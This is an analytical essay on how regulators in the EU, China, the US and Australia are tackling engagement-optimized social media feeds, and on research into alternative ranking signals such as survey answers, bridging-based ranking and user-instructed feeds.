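The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok and Meta in 2024 and took about two years to reach its first preliminary findings on addictive design. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) covers infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and TikTok's "highly personalised recommender system". In July, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) made similar criticisms of Meta. It added that Meta had disregarded information about how long minors use its apps at night, and that people can easily dismiss its time-management tools, including those on by default for teenagers. A third set of findings, in November, concerned only TikTok's For You feed.

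| Findings in 2026 | Changes the Commission wants |
|---|---|
| February, TikTok | Phase out infinite scroll, add effective breaks (including at night), adapt the recommender |
| July, Facebook and Instagram | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, make the recommender "less engagement-oriented" |
| November, TikTok's For You feed | Stop using viewing time to recommend videos, rely more on explicit preferences, make controls easier to use, test the algorithm regularly |

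The November findings come closest to addressing what the feed optimizes for. One official said the investigation was "addressing a business model" (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). Officials believed it was the first enforcement action of its kind in the world.

According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, which may look harmless on their own but can do damage when repeated. They concluded that pressing "not interested" may not change the feed because the algorithm prioritises viewing time over the user's request. This fits the audit by Kaplan and colleagues, in which unwanted topics returned once accounts stopped pressing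 the button.

TikTok rejected the February findings as "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*) and called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). All three sets of findings are preliminary, so neither company has yet had to change its ranking because of them.

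The Commission may also struggle to defend them. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the Meta decision has a "contestable legal basis" and is easier to understand as strategy and symbolism. The scientific evidence is another weak point, because researchers haven't separated the effect of ranking on mental health from the effect of the whole platform. But Article 34 is about risk, so the Commission may not need the causal proof that an economist would want. Martin reports that TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems.

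Removing viewing time from TikTok's formula would be the clearest change that any law has made to a feed's objective. It might still achieve less than it seems to, because TikTok could choose the weights for likes, comments and shares that held people longest in A/B tests. To prevent this, the Commission would have to examine how TikTok judges those tests. It could do this, because it can demand internal data and used Meta's internal documents in the July case.

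The act has led TikTok to withdraw one feature designed to raise engagement. In April 2024 TikTok launched a programme in France and Spain that gave users points, exchangeable for vouchers, for tasks such as watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings within weeks, TikTok suspended the programme almost immediately, and by August it had made a binding promise not to bring the programme back in the EU. The programme was probably much easier to give up than viewing time, because it was new and few people or businesses depended on it.

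### The next European laws

In November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. The Act would clarify that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision", as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. Consumer law could then apply to a feed design that keeps people scrolling, even if they never buy anything.

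Article 17 would require companies to let users turn off features that the companies designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably have expected to encourage it (Stanciuc 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). The listed features include autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and streaks (Domínguez de Olazábal 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). Engagement ranking isn't listed, though the general wording might cover it.

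The Commission considered having such features off by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for a campaign group, reports that the Commission rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. This is some evidence of lock-in in lawmaking, because the businesses built around engagement became a reason not to regulate it more strictly. The worry about consumers may also have been sincere. Of the people who supported EU action in the public consultation, 58% wanted features like these to be opt-in, but people who answer consultations aren't typical of consumers.

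Industry lobbied against the act, and the proposal is milder than some early ideas. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts* describes measures under discussion in early 2025, including turning addictive features off by default and letting users opt out of algorithmic recommendations. The lobbying may have helped make the proposal milder, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

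The European Parliament asked for a law on addictive design in December 2023. Three years later, neither Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, has taken a position on the proposed Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the act would apply 12 months after entering into force, so it is unlikely to affect any feed before 2028.

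Bot Mutiny reports that a separate proposal from September, the KIDS Act, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. It addresses the objective more directly than the other European texts, but the word "solely" could leave it with almost no effect. A formula that gave 99% of its weight to engagement and 1% to survey answers wouldn't rely solely on engagement. YouTube, which already uses survey ratings, might not have to change anything.

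### China's rules on algorithms

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation took effect in March 2022 and regulate the objective more directly than the European rules do. They prohibit algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Companies must let users turn off personalized recommendations and delete the interest labels that the service has assigned to them, and services that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the government. Companies must also promote "mainstream values" and put approved kinds of content in prominent places, such as the first screen of an app and lists of trending topics.

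This shows that a government can order platforms to rank by something other than engagement. But the new objective serves the state, which uses the same rules to control political speech, and it isn't obviously closer to what users want.

The rules cap fines at only 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). Regulators have much stronger tools, including the power to suspend a service's updates. They also rely heavily on campaigns in which companies must inspect and correct their own systems. One ran for most of 2022. Another, from November 2024 to February 2025, targeted feeds that keep showing people the same kind of content, manipulated trending lists, and algorithms that set unfair prices or put excessive pressure on delivery workers.

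Companies responded with new controls and public explanations, but at least one major feed kept its basic method. Douyin, TikTok's sister app in China, explained in 2025 that it ranks a video by combining the predicted probabilities of user actions with the value it assigns to each action. X uses the same kind of scoring formula. Douyin says it also considers other goals, such as variety. The values it assigns may have changed a lot, but outsiders can't check. There also seem to be no independent measurements of Chinese feeds before and after either campaign, and no reliable figures on how many users turn personalization off.

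### California and New York

California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, both from 2024, bar platforms from giving "addictive feeds" to people under 18 without a parent's consent. They essentially define an addictive feed as one that selects or orders posts using information about the user or their device, with exceptions such as searches and accounts the user has chosen to follow. A chronological feed of followed accounts is therefore legal.

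Like Article 38, these laws target personalization. A platform could legally show every teenager in California the posts that drew the most comments that day, but it would need a parent's consent to personalize a feed using a teenager's answers about which posts were worthwhile. The laws would still remove a lot of engagement ranking, because a system predicts a person's behaviour much less accurately without that person's history. They also change the default, which the Digital Services Act's right to opt out does not.

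NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law under the First Amendment. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block the law's restrictions on feeds. The court thought that whether a feed is protected speech could depend on how its algorithm works, so a trade group couldn't settle the question for all its members at once. Meta, Google and TikTok then filed their own lawsuits. The appeals court had blocked a requirement to hide like counts by default, but Meta later accepted that requirement in its settlement with the states.

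Until January 2027, California's restrictions on feeds protect only users a platform knows are minors. After that, platforms must take reasonable steps to work out who is an adult. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalizes the rules her office first proposed in September 2025. NetChoice considers New York's law unconstitutional too. No published data show that either law has changed what teenagers see, how long they stay, or how many parents consent to a personalized feed.

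### Australia's minimum age

Under Australia's law, platforms face fines of up to A$49.5 million if they don't do enough to keep out under-16s, but the law doesn't regulate ranking. By mid-January 2026, a month after it took effect, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, nearly two for every Australian aged 8 to 15.

This figure makes the law look more effective than it has been. The regulator's surveys, described in the section on mental health, found that the share of under-16s with an account fell by only about ten percentage points and that most still used social media. Many of the removed accounts were presumably spare or inactive, and some children opened new ones.

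The law could even weaken protection for children who stay on the platforms. A 14-year-old who claims to be 18 gets an adult's feed, without the limits that platforms apply to teenagers. Platforms also have less reason to design a better feed for 14-year-olds if none are supposed to be using the platform. The law doesn't change the feed for anyone aged 16 or over.

Other governments are copying the idea before there is good evidence on its effects. Spain announced a ban for under-16s in February 2026, according to Europe.Table's *TikTok* (2026). Dittmer writes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (2026) that most EU countries have turned towards bans for teenagers, and regards this as a setback for attempts to change platform design.

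### Do common rules remove the penalty for moving first?

The best economic argument for these laws is that they bind competitors at the same time, so each company should lose less than if it alone made its feed less engaging. A company whose leaders privately wanted a better objective might welcome such a law.

European enforcement gives up part of this advantage. The Digital Services Act applies to all the largest platforms, but the Commission pursues them one by one. If it ordered TikTok to stop optimizing for viewing time next year while Instagram and YouTube continued, TikTok would be at much the same disadvantage as a company that moved first by choice. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, argues that the findings on TikTok have implications for other platforms with similar feeds, but those platforms can wait to see whether the findings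 stand. Dittmer proposes setting binding design standards in advance and making companies prove that they comply. If the standards took effect for every company on the same date, this approach would fit the economic argument much better.

Delaying compliance can also save a company as much as it is later fined. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) puts TikTok's worldwide turnover at over €30 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine of 6% would be about €1.8 billion. If a fifth of this turnover came from the EU, and TikTok would lose 10% of that fifth by no longer optimizing for viewing time (both percentages are invented), complying would cost €600 million a year. Three years of delay would then save as much as the maximum fine. Stokel-Walker instead applies the 6% to TikTok's parent, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for a turnover of $186 billion in 2025. On that basis the maximum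 fine is about $11 billion, far more than three years of delay would save.

Ignoring a final decision would be expensive on either basis, because the Commission can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. On the smaller figure, these could reach €1.5 billion a year, more than twice the assumed cost of complying. The weakness is therefore mainly in the years before a decision. Dittmer blames the act's reliance on platforms' own risk reports, which leaves regulators to prove that the reports omit something.

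Free speech protections are a more serious obstacle to regulating feeds in the United States than in Europe. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the Constitution protects a platform's decisions about which posts to show when it applies its own content standards. The majority did not decide whether this protection covers an algorithm that responds only to how users behave. A platform that ranks purely by engagement may therefore have the weakest claim to protection, so a law against using certain behavioural signals would probably be safer from a constitutional challenge than one requiring platforms to rank by quality. China's rules show why people might not want a government to have the power to impose quality rankings.

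Laws that protect only minors create a privacy problem, because a platform can't identify minors without checking or estimating the age of adults too. In 2025, hackers obtained images of identity documents from about 70,000 users of Discord, a chat service, many of whom had submitted them to prove their age. Turning off addictive features by default for everyone, the option the Commission rejected, would have needed no age checks.

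## Can a feed built on another objective keep its users?

A company that stops ranking by engagement, by choice or by order, needs something else to rank by. The simplest replacement is a chronological feed, but it loses users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on 18 people, mostly from large platforms, who came together to compare what their companies had learned. Several platforms had kept some users on chronological feeds for months or years, and those users spent much less time there and came back less often. On Twitter, they saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

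A chronological feed is a somewhat unfair test of the alternatives, because it ignores almost everything a platform knows about a post and its reader. Other designs keep the prediction models and change what they predict.

### Survey answers and quality ratings

A non-engagement signal is ranking information other than engagement, such as survey answers or quality ratings. To use survey answers, a platform asks a small random sample of users about posts they have just seen, predicts everyone else's answers, as YouTube does with its star ratings, and adds the predictions to its scoring formula. A quality rating $Q$ is the same for every viewer and comes from paid raters, or from a model that imitates them:

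$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \times P(\text{action}_i) + w_s \times P(\text{good answer}) + w_q \times Q$$

The effect of survey answers on the ranking depends on their weight, $w_s$. In the example with Twitter's 2023 weights, the friendly bus timetable scored 0.218 and the insult to bus riders 0.554. Suppose 70% of readers would call the timetable worth their time and 20% would say so of the insult. The timetable ranks first only if $w_s$ is above 0.67, which is more than the weight of a like. With a weight of 0.1, the insult would still rank first, even though the company could truthfully say that it ranks by survey answers.

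Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. Predictions of people's answers are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and real answers, which means the model explains about 4% of the variation. Weak predictions can still help across many posts. When Facebook added a "worth your time" prediction to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test.

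In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking with survey signals brings users back, though several platforms said that some of their signals did. Meta has since published some evidence. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks viewers how well a video matches their interests. The ranking system modestly boosts videos it predicts viewers will rate highly and demotes those it predicts they will rate poorly. In an A/B test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta says retention also improved, but gives no figure.

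This is good evidence that survey answers and engagement can rise together, at least for that question. But a teenager with an eating disorder might honestly say that a dieting video matches their interests perfectly. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a Meta survey about whether people intend to return to the platform. Such a survey is mainly a better way to predict engagement.

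### Losses that later became gains

Companies mostly judge changes by tests of two weeks or less, but some changes that eventually help look bad for longer than that. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26 experts at a workshop agreed that effects seldom switch from negative to positive. At Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of experiments. Changes to content quality are one of the exceptions, and a better objective would require those changes.

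| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends fewer notifications | Use falls | Use is higher after a year |
| Facebook drops some quality ratings for a test group | Posts viewed rise by about 0.4% after a month | Activity is lower after two years |
| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Watch time falls by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time is higher after three months |

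An experiment in *Impatient Bandits* (2025) deliberately made the same trade, ranking podcasts by predicted listening over 60 days. People discovered slightly fewer new shows per recommendation, but the number of days on which they returned to a show rose by over 10%.

Short tests are also bad at measuring retention. Sigerson and colleagues report that the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If it approaches that size exponentially, a two-week test sees only

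$$1 - 2^{-14/30} \approx 28\%$$

of it. A change that costs some clicks at once and gradually brings people back could easily fail.

So some of what looks like lock-in may come from companies ending tests too early, which they could fix without sacrificing anything. But the workshop participants warned that reversals are overrepresented in published cases because they make better stories. All these changes also succeeded by the company's usual measure, increased use. If a better feed permanently made people scroll less, a longer test would only measure the loss more accurately.

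### Bridging-based ranking

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that win approval from people who usually disagree. The simplest version predicts approval separately for two opposing groups and ranks each post by the lower prediction.

| Post | Left approves | Right approves | Average | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mockery of right-wing voters | 60% | 4% | 32% | 4% |
| Explanation of a new housing law | 28% | 24% | 26% | 24% |
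| A puppy falling asleep | 45% | 40% | 42.5% | 40% |

Ranking by average approval puts the mockery above the housing law, and a feed personalized for a left-wing reader would favour the mockery even more, by 60 to 28. Bridging puts the housing law above the mockery but still leaves the puppy on top, so a platform that applied it to everything might show hardly any politics.

X uses a similar method for Community Notes, the corrections that users write for misleading posts. A note appears only if raters who tend to disagree with each other find it helpful. When Facebook studied comments in 2020, it found that those that drew engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that appealed to one side.

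The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues on Facebook, Reddit and X, tested two kinds of bridging. One promoted posts whose writing showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning. The other, Diverse Approval, used a language model to predict whether both the average Republican and the average Democrat would find a post valuable, interesting and engaging. Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues only with other posts about those issues, which avoids the puppy problem.

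Time spent on X rose overall, but Diverse Approval significantly reduced it and had no significant effect on time on the other two sites. The feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage had the best overall result. It reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations and slightly increased people's trust in others, without significantly worsening their reported experiences.

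Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume a platform has already found the best trade-off between its business interests and society's. X seems a plausible example, since its 2023 formula apparently left out viewing time. Now that the formula includes it, a new test might show less room for improvement.

The experiment is weaker evidence about whether users would stay, because participants kept their ordinary feeds on their phones and could use those if they disliked the new one. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. The researchers found no sign that any particular feed made people more likely to drop out, which is mildly encouraging.

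### Feeds that follow written instructions

A language model can also rank posts by what a user asks for in plain words, such as "local news and woodworking, no celebrity gossip". *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for Bluesky that does this in four steps.

1. A language model turns the request into a list of sources and rules for what to include or leave out.
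2. The system collects posts from those accounts, hashtags, searches and existing feeds.
3. A language model scores each post against the rules.
4. The system orders the posts by the mix of relevance, recency and popularity that the user has chosen.

Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai over several weeks. They found new material and filtered out toxic posts. But making a feed took more effort than they were used to and some struggled with it, whereas many people open these apps because they want to make no effort.

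*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tests a browser extension of the same name, meant to reduce the work of telling YouTube Shorts what you want. The extension tracks what someone watches, suggests preferences, and occasionally prompts them to say whether a video fits those preferences. It then adds and removes videos, and fakes viewing behaviour to train YouTube's own recommender on what the user says they want. In a ten-day test with 15 people, 49.3% of the videos in Compass feeds were ones the user wanted to see, compared with 20.3% for a version that waited for users to take the initiative.

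Users of Compass refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, against 0.14 times in the other group. With groups this small, 0.14 probably means one person made one change. So most people apparently won't maintain a feed unless something prompts them. The two studies had 30 participants in total, and neither followed people long enough to measure retention. Running a language model over every post is also expensive and slow, which El Malki and colleagues give as one reason large platforms haven't widely adopted the idea.

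An instruction to users can also have the opposite effect if the recommender still learns from engagement. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports an experiment on a Chinese short-video app that was meant to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app boosted short videos in which celebrities told viewers to get some sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week. The recommender had apparently learned that many of these viewers liked celebrities, so it showed them more celebrity videos. The effect is surprisingly large, given that only 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, and it needs replicating. But a company that adds healthier posts to an engagement-trained feed should at least check what the feed learns from them.

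### The controls platforms already offer

Large platforms have released simpler versions of these tools. Facebook has "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, which temporarily raise or lower the ranking score of a reel and others like it, according to Meta's *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels* (2023). In December 2025, Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm", an editable list of the topics Instagram infers a user likes in Reels. Threads users can write a post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something, and their feed adjusts for three days. X has a "not interested" button and a Following feed, and Musk said in 2025 that people would be able to change their feeds by asking Grok, X's chatbot.

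At most of the platforms that Cunningham and colleagues heard from, no more than a few percent of people used such controls, apart from following accounts. Defaults matter far more. An internal Meta document from 2021 reported that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

Rarely used feedback buttons can still improve everyone's feed if the platform trains a model on the responses. When Facebook used "hide this post" and similar feedback to predict what other people would dislike, more users said posts were worth their time (up 3.3%), and inflammatory viral posts became 8–10% less common. This seems a better use of the buttons than expecting each user to fix their own feed.

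### Bluesky and Mastodon

Bluesky offers a chronological feed, a recommended feed, and many others that outsiders have built. A user can add a feed of science posts or bird photographs as easily as they can follow an account. Building a feed is harder because the usual tools require people to write filters and rules. Barua and colleagues note that only a small fraction of users ever build one.

Bluesky keeps gaining accounts while losing active users. It had 48 million accounts in early December 2026 (bskycheck, *Bluesky statistics*), but only 2.7 million were active during one week in mid-November (bskycheck, 2026, *Bluesky this week*). *Bluesky lost half its active users* (Lagidze, 2026) cites estimates that monthly users of the mobile app fell from 22.1 million in late 2024 to 10.7 million in spring 2026. Threads, which Meta ranks largely by engagement, has passed 147 million daily users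 (Rojas, 2026, *A decentralized rival gained 10 million users in two months*).

Threads and Bluesky differ in more than their ranking objectives. Meta could promote Threads to everyone on Instagram, and people could sign up with their existing Instagram accounts. Bluesky got its largest wave of users from a single political event, and many of them later stopped using it. Those who remain aren't obviously less attached than Threads users. Syzov (2026) reports in *Активна база користувачів Bluesky скорочується* that about 29% of Bluesky's monthly users open the app on a given day, roughly the same share as on Threads. This comparison slightly favors Bluesky, because its least interested users have already left.

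Mastodon shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order and promises "no algorithms or ads". According to the developer Matt Birchler, quoted in *Mastodon 5* (Tsai, 2026), Mastodon gained over 2 million active users in the month after Musk bought Twitter, fell to about 1.1 million by the next summer, and has slowly declined since. Hubert (2026) reported that the wider fediverse, the network of independent servers that includes Mastodon, had slightly more than 1.3 million monthly users in October 2026, and thought this was more than the year before.

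Mastodon's small size has causes besides its feed. New users have to pick a server, and volunteers run most of the servers. When a serious flaw in the PHP programming language became public in October, some administrators had to shut their servers down temporarily (Hof, 2026, *Fediverse Report*). The EU's proposed KIDS Act, which is meant to improve engagement-ranked feeds, could add to the burden on Mastodon, which doesn't have such a feed. Hof argues that the fediverse couldn't comply with the act, because it assumes that one company controls a network's accounts, apps and algorithm.

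Mastodon shows that a network with no advertisers to satisfy can survive without engagement ranking, and some of its users don't want it to grow. Nobody has yet shown that a feed without engagement ranking can keep a mass audience.

### Would the new signals fail in the same way?

Survey answers and bridging scores are proxies too. "Does this post make you angry?" and "Would this post make people angry?" get noticeably different answers, so whoever writes the question strongly influences the feed. Participants in the 2024 workshop described testing different wordings to find "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention".

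People will also game any signal that brings them an audience. Some Twitter users have already reported posts to harm opponents. An author who wanted a high bridging score could phrase an attack politely, and a language model might not detect it. Random surveys are harder to manipulate, because activists can't volunteer to answer them.

Combining proxies helps if they have different flaws. In the toy model where engagement is value plus provocation, value accounts for half of a top-ranked post's engagement. Adding a survey score that consists of value plus an independent flaw of the same size raises value's share of the combined score to two thirds. The improvement would shrink if authors learned to exploit both flaws with the same trick.

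### Would the harms remain anyway?

Some of the problems may come from social networks themselves. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a network of 500 users, each played by a language model with a persona based on an American survey respondent. The users posted about the news, reposted and followed each other. About 92% of follows were within the same political camp, a tenth of the users had 75–80% of all followers, and strong partisans were slightly more popular than moderates.

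Larooij and Törnberg then tried six reforms. A chronological feed spread attention much more evenly, but it left the network just as divided and gave extreme users more influence relative to others. Promoting constructive posts reduced the advantage of strong partisans and cut same-camp follows to about 87%, but it concentrated attention on fewer posts. The other four, including hiding follower counts and showing more posts from the other side, did little to reduce division or the advantage of partisans.

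They conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. Their basic version doesn't quite show that, because half the posts each user saw came from strangers and were chosen for their popularity. The chronological version is a fairer test, and the division persisted in it.

Evidence is mixed on how much to trust simulated users. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) found that a modest change to the starting network could turn a mostly mixed simulation into something like an echo chamber. But *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) compared one simulated reform with a similar experiment on real people and found effects in the same direction. Simulations are probably useful for choosing which ideas to test. Larooij and Törnberg's simulation didn't measure retention,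 however, because its users couldn't get bored and leave.

### Who chooses the values?

Somebody has to decide, for example, that compassion should count for more than righteous anger. Stray and colleagues say they aimed to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it, but people who are losing a conflict may not see the difference. Bridging also favors what both sides already accept, so an early campaign for women's right to vote would have scored very low.

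Users could choose how their own feeds are ranked. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people re-rank their feeds by 78 qualities, including wisdom and usefulness. But few people use even one button to adjust their feeds, so most would still see a feed ranked by the company's default.

Engagement ranking also involves a choice of values, since it counts an angry reply as a success, but it is easier to defend in public. A company that ranks by clicks can say it is giving people what they respond to, while one that ranks by "reasoning" has to explain to a politician why their posts scored badly. Facebook's managers feared this kind of complaint when they weakened proposals that might have seemed to target conservatives, and better retention would not remove that fear.
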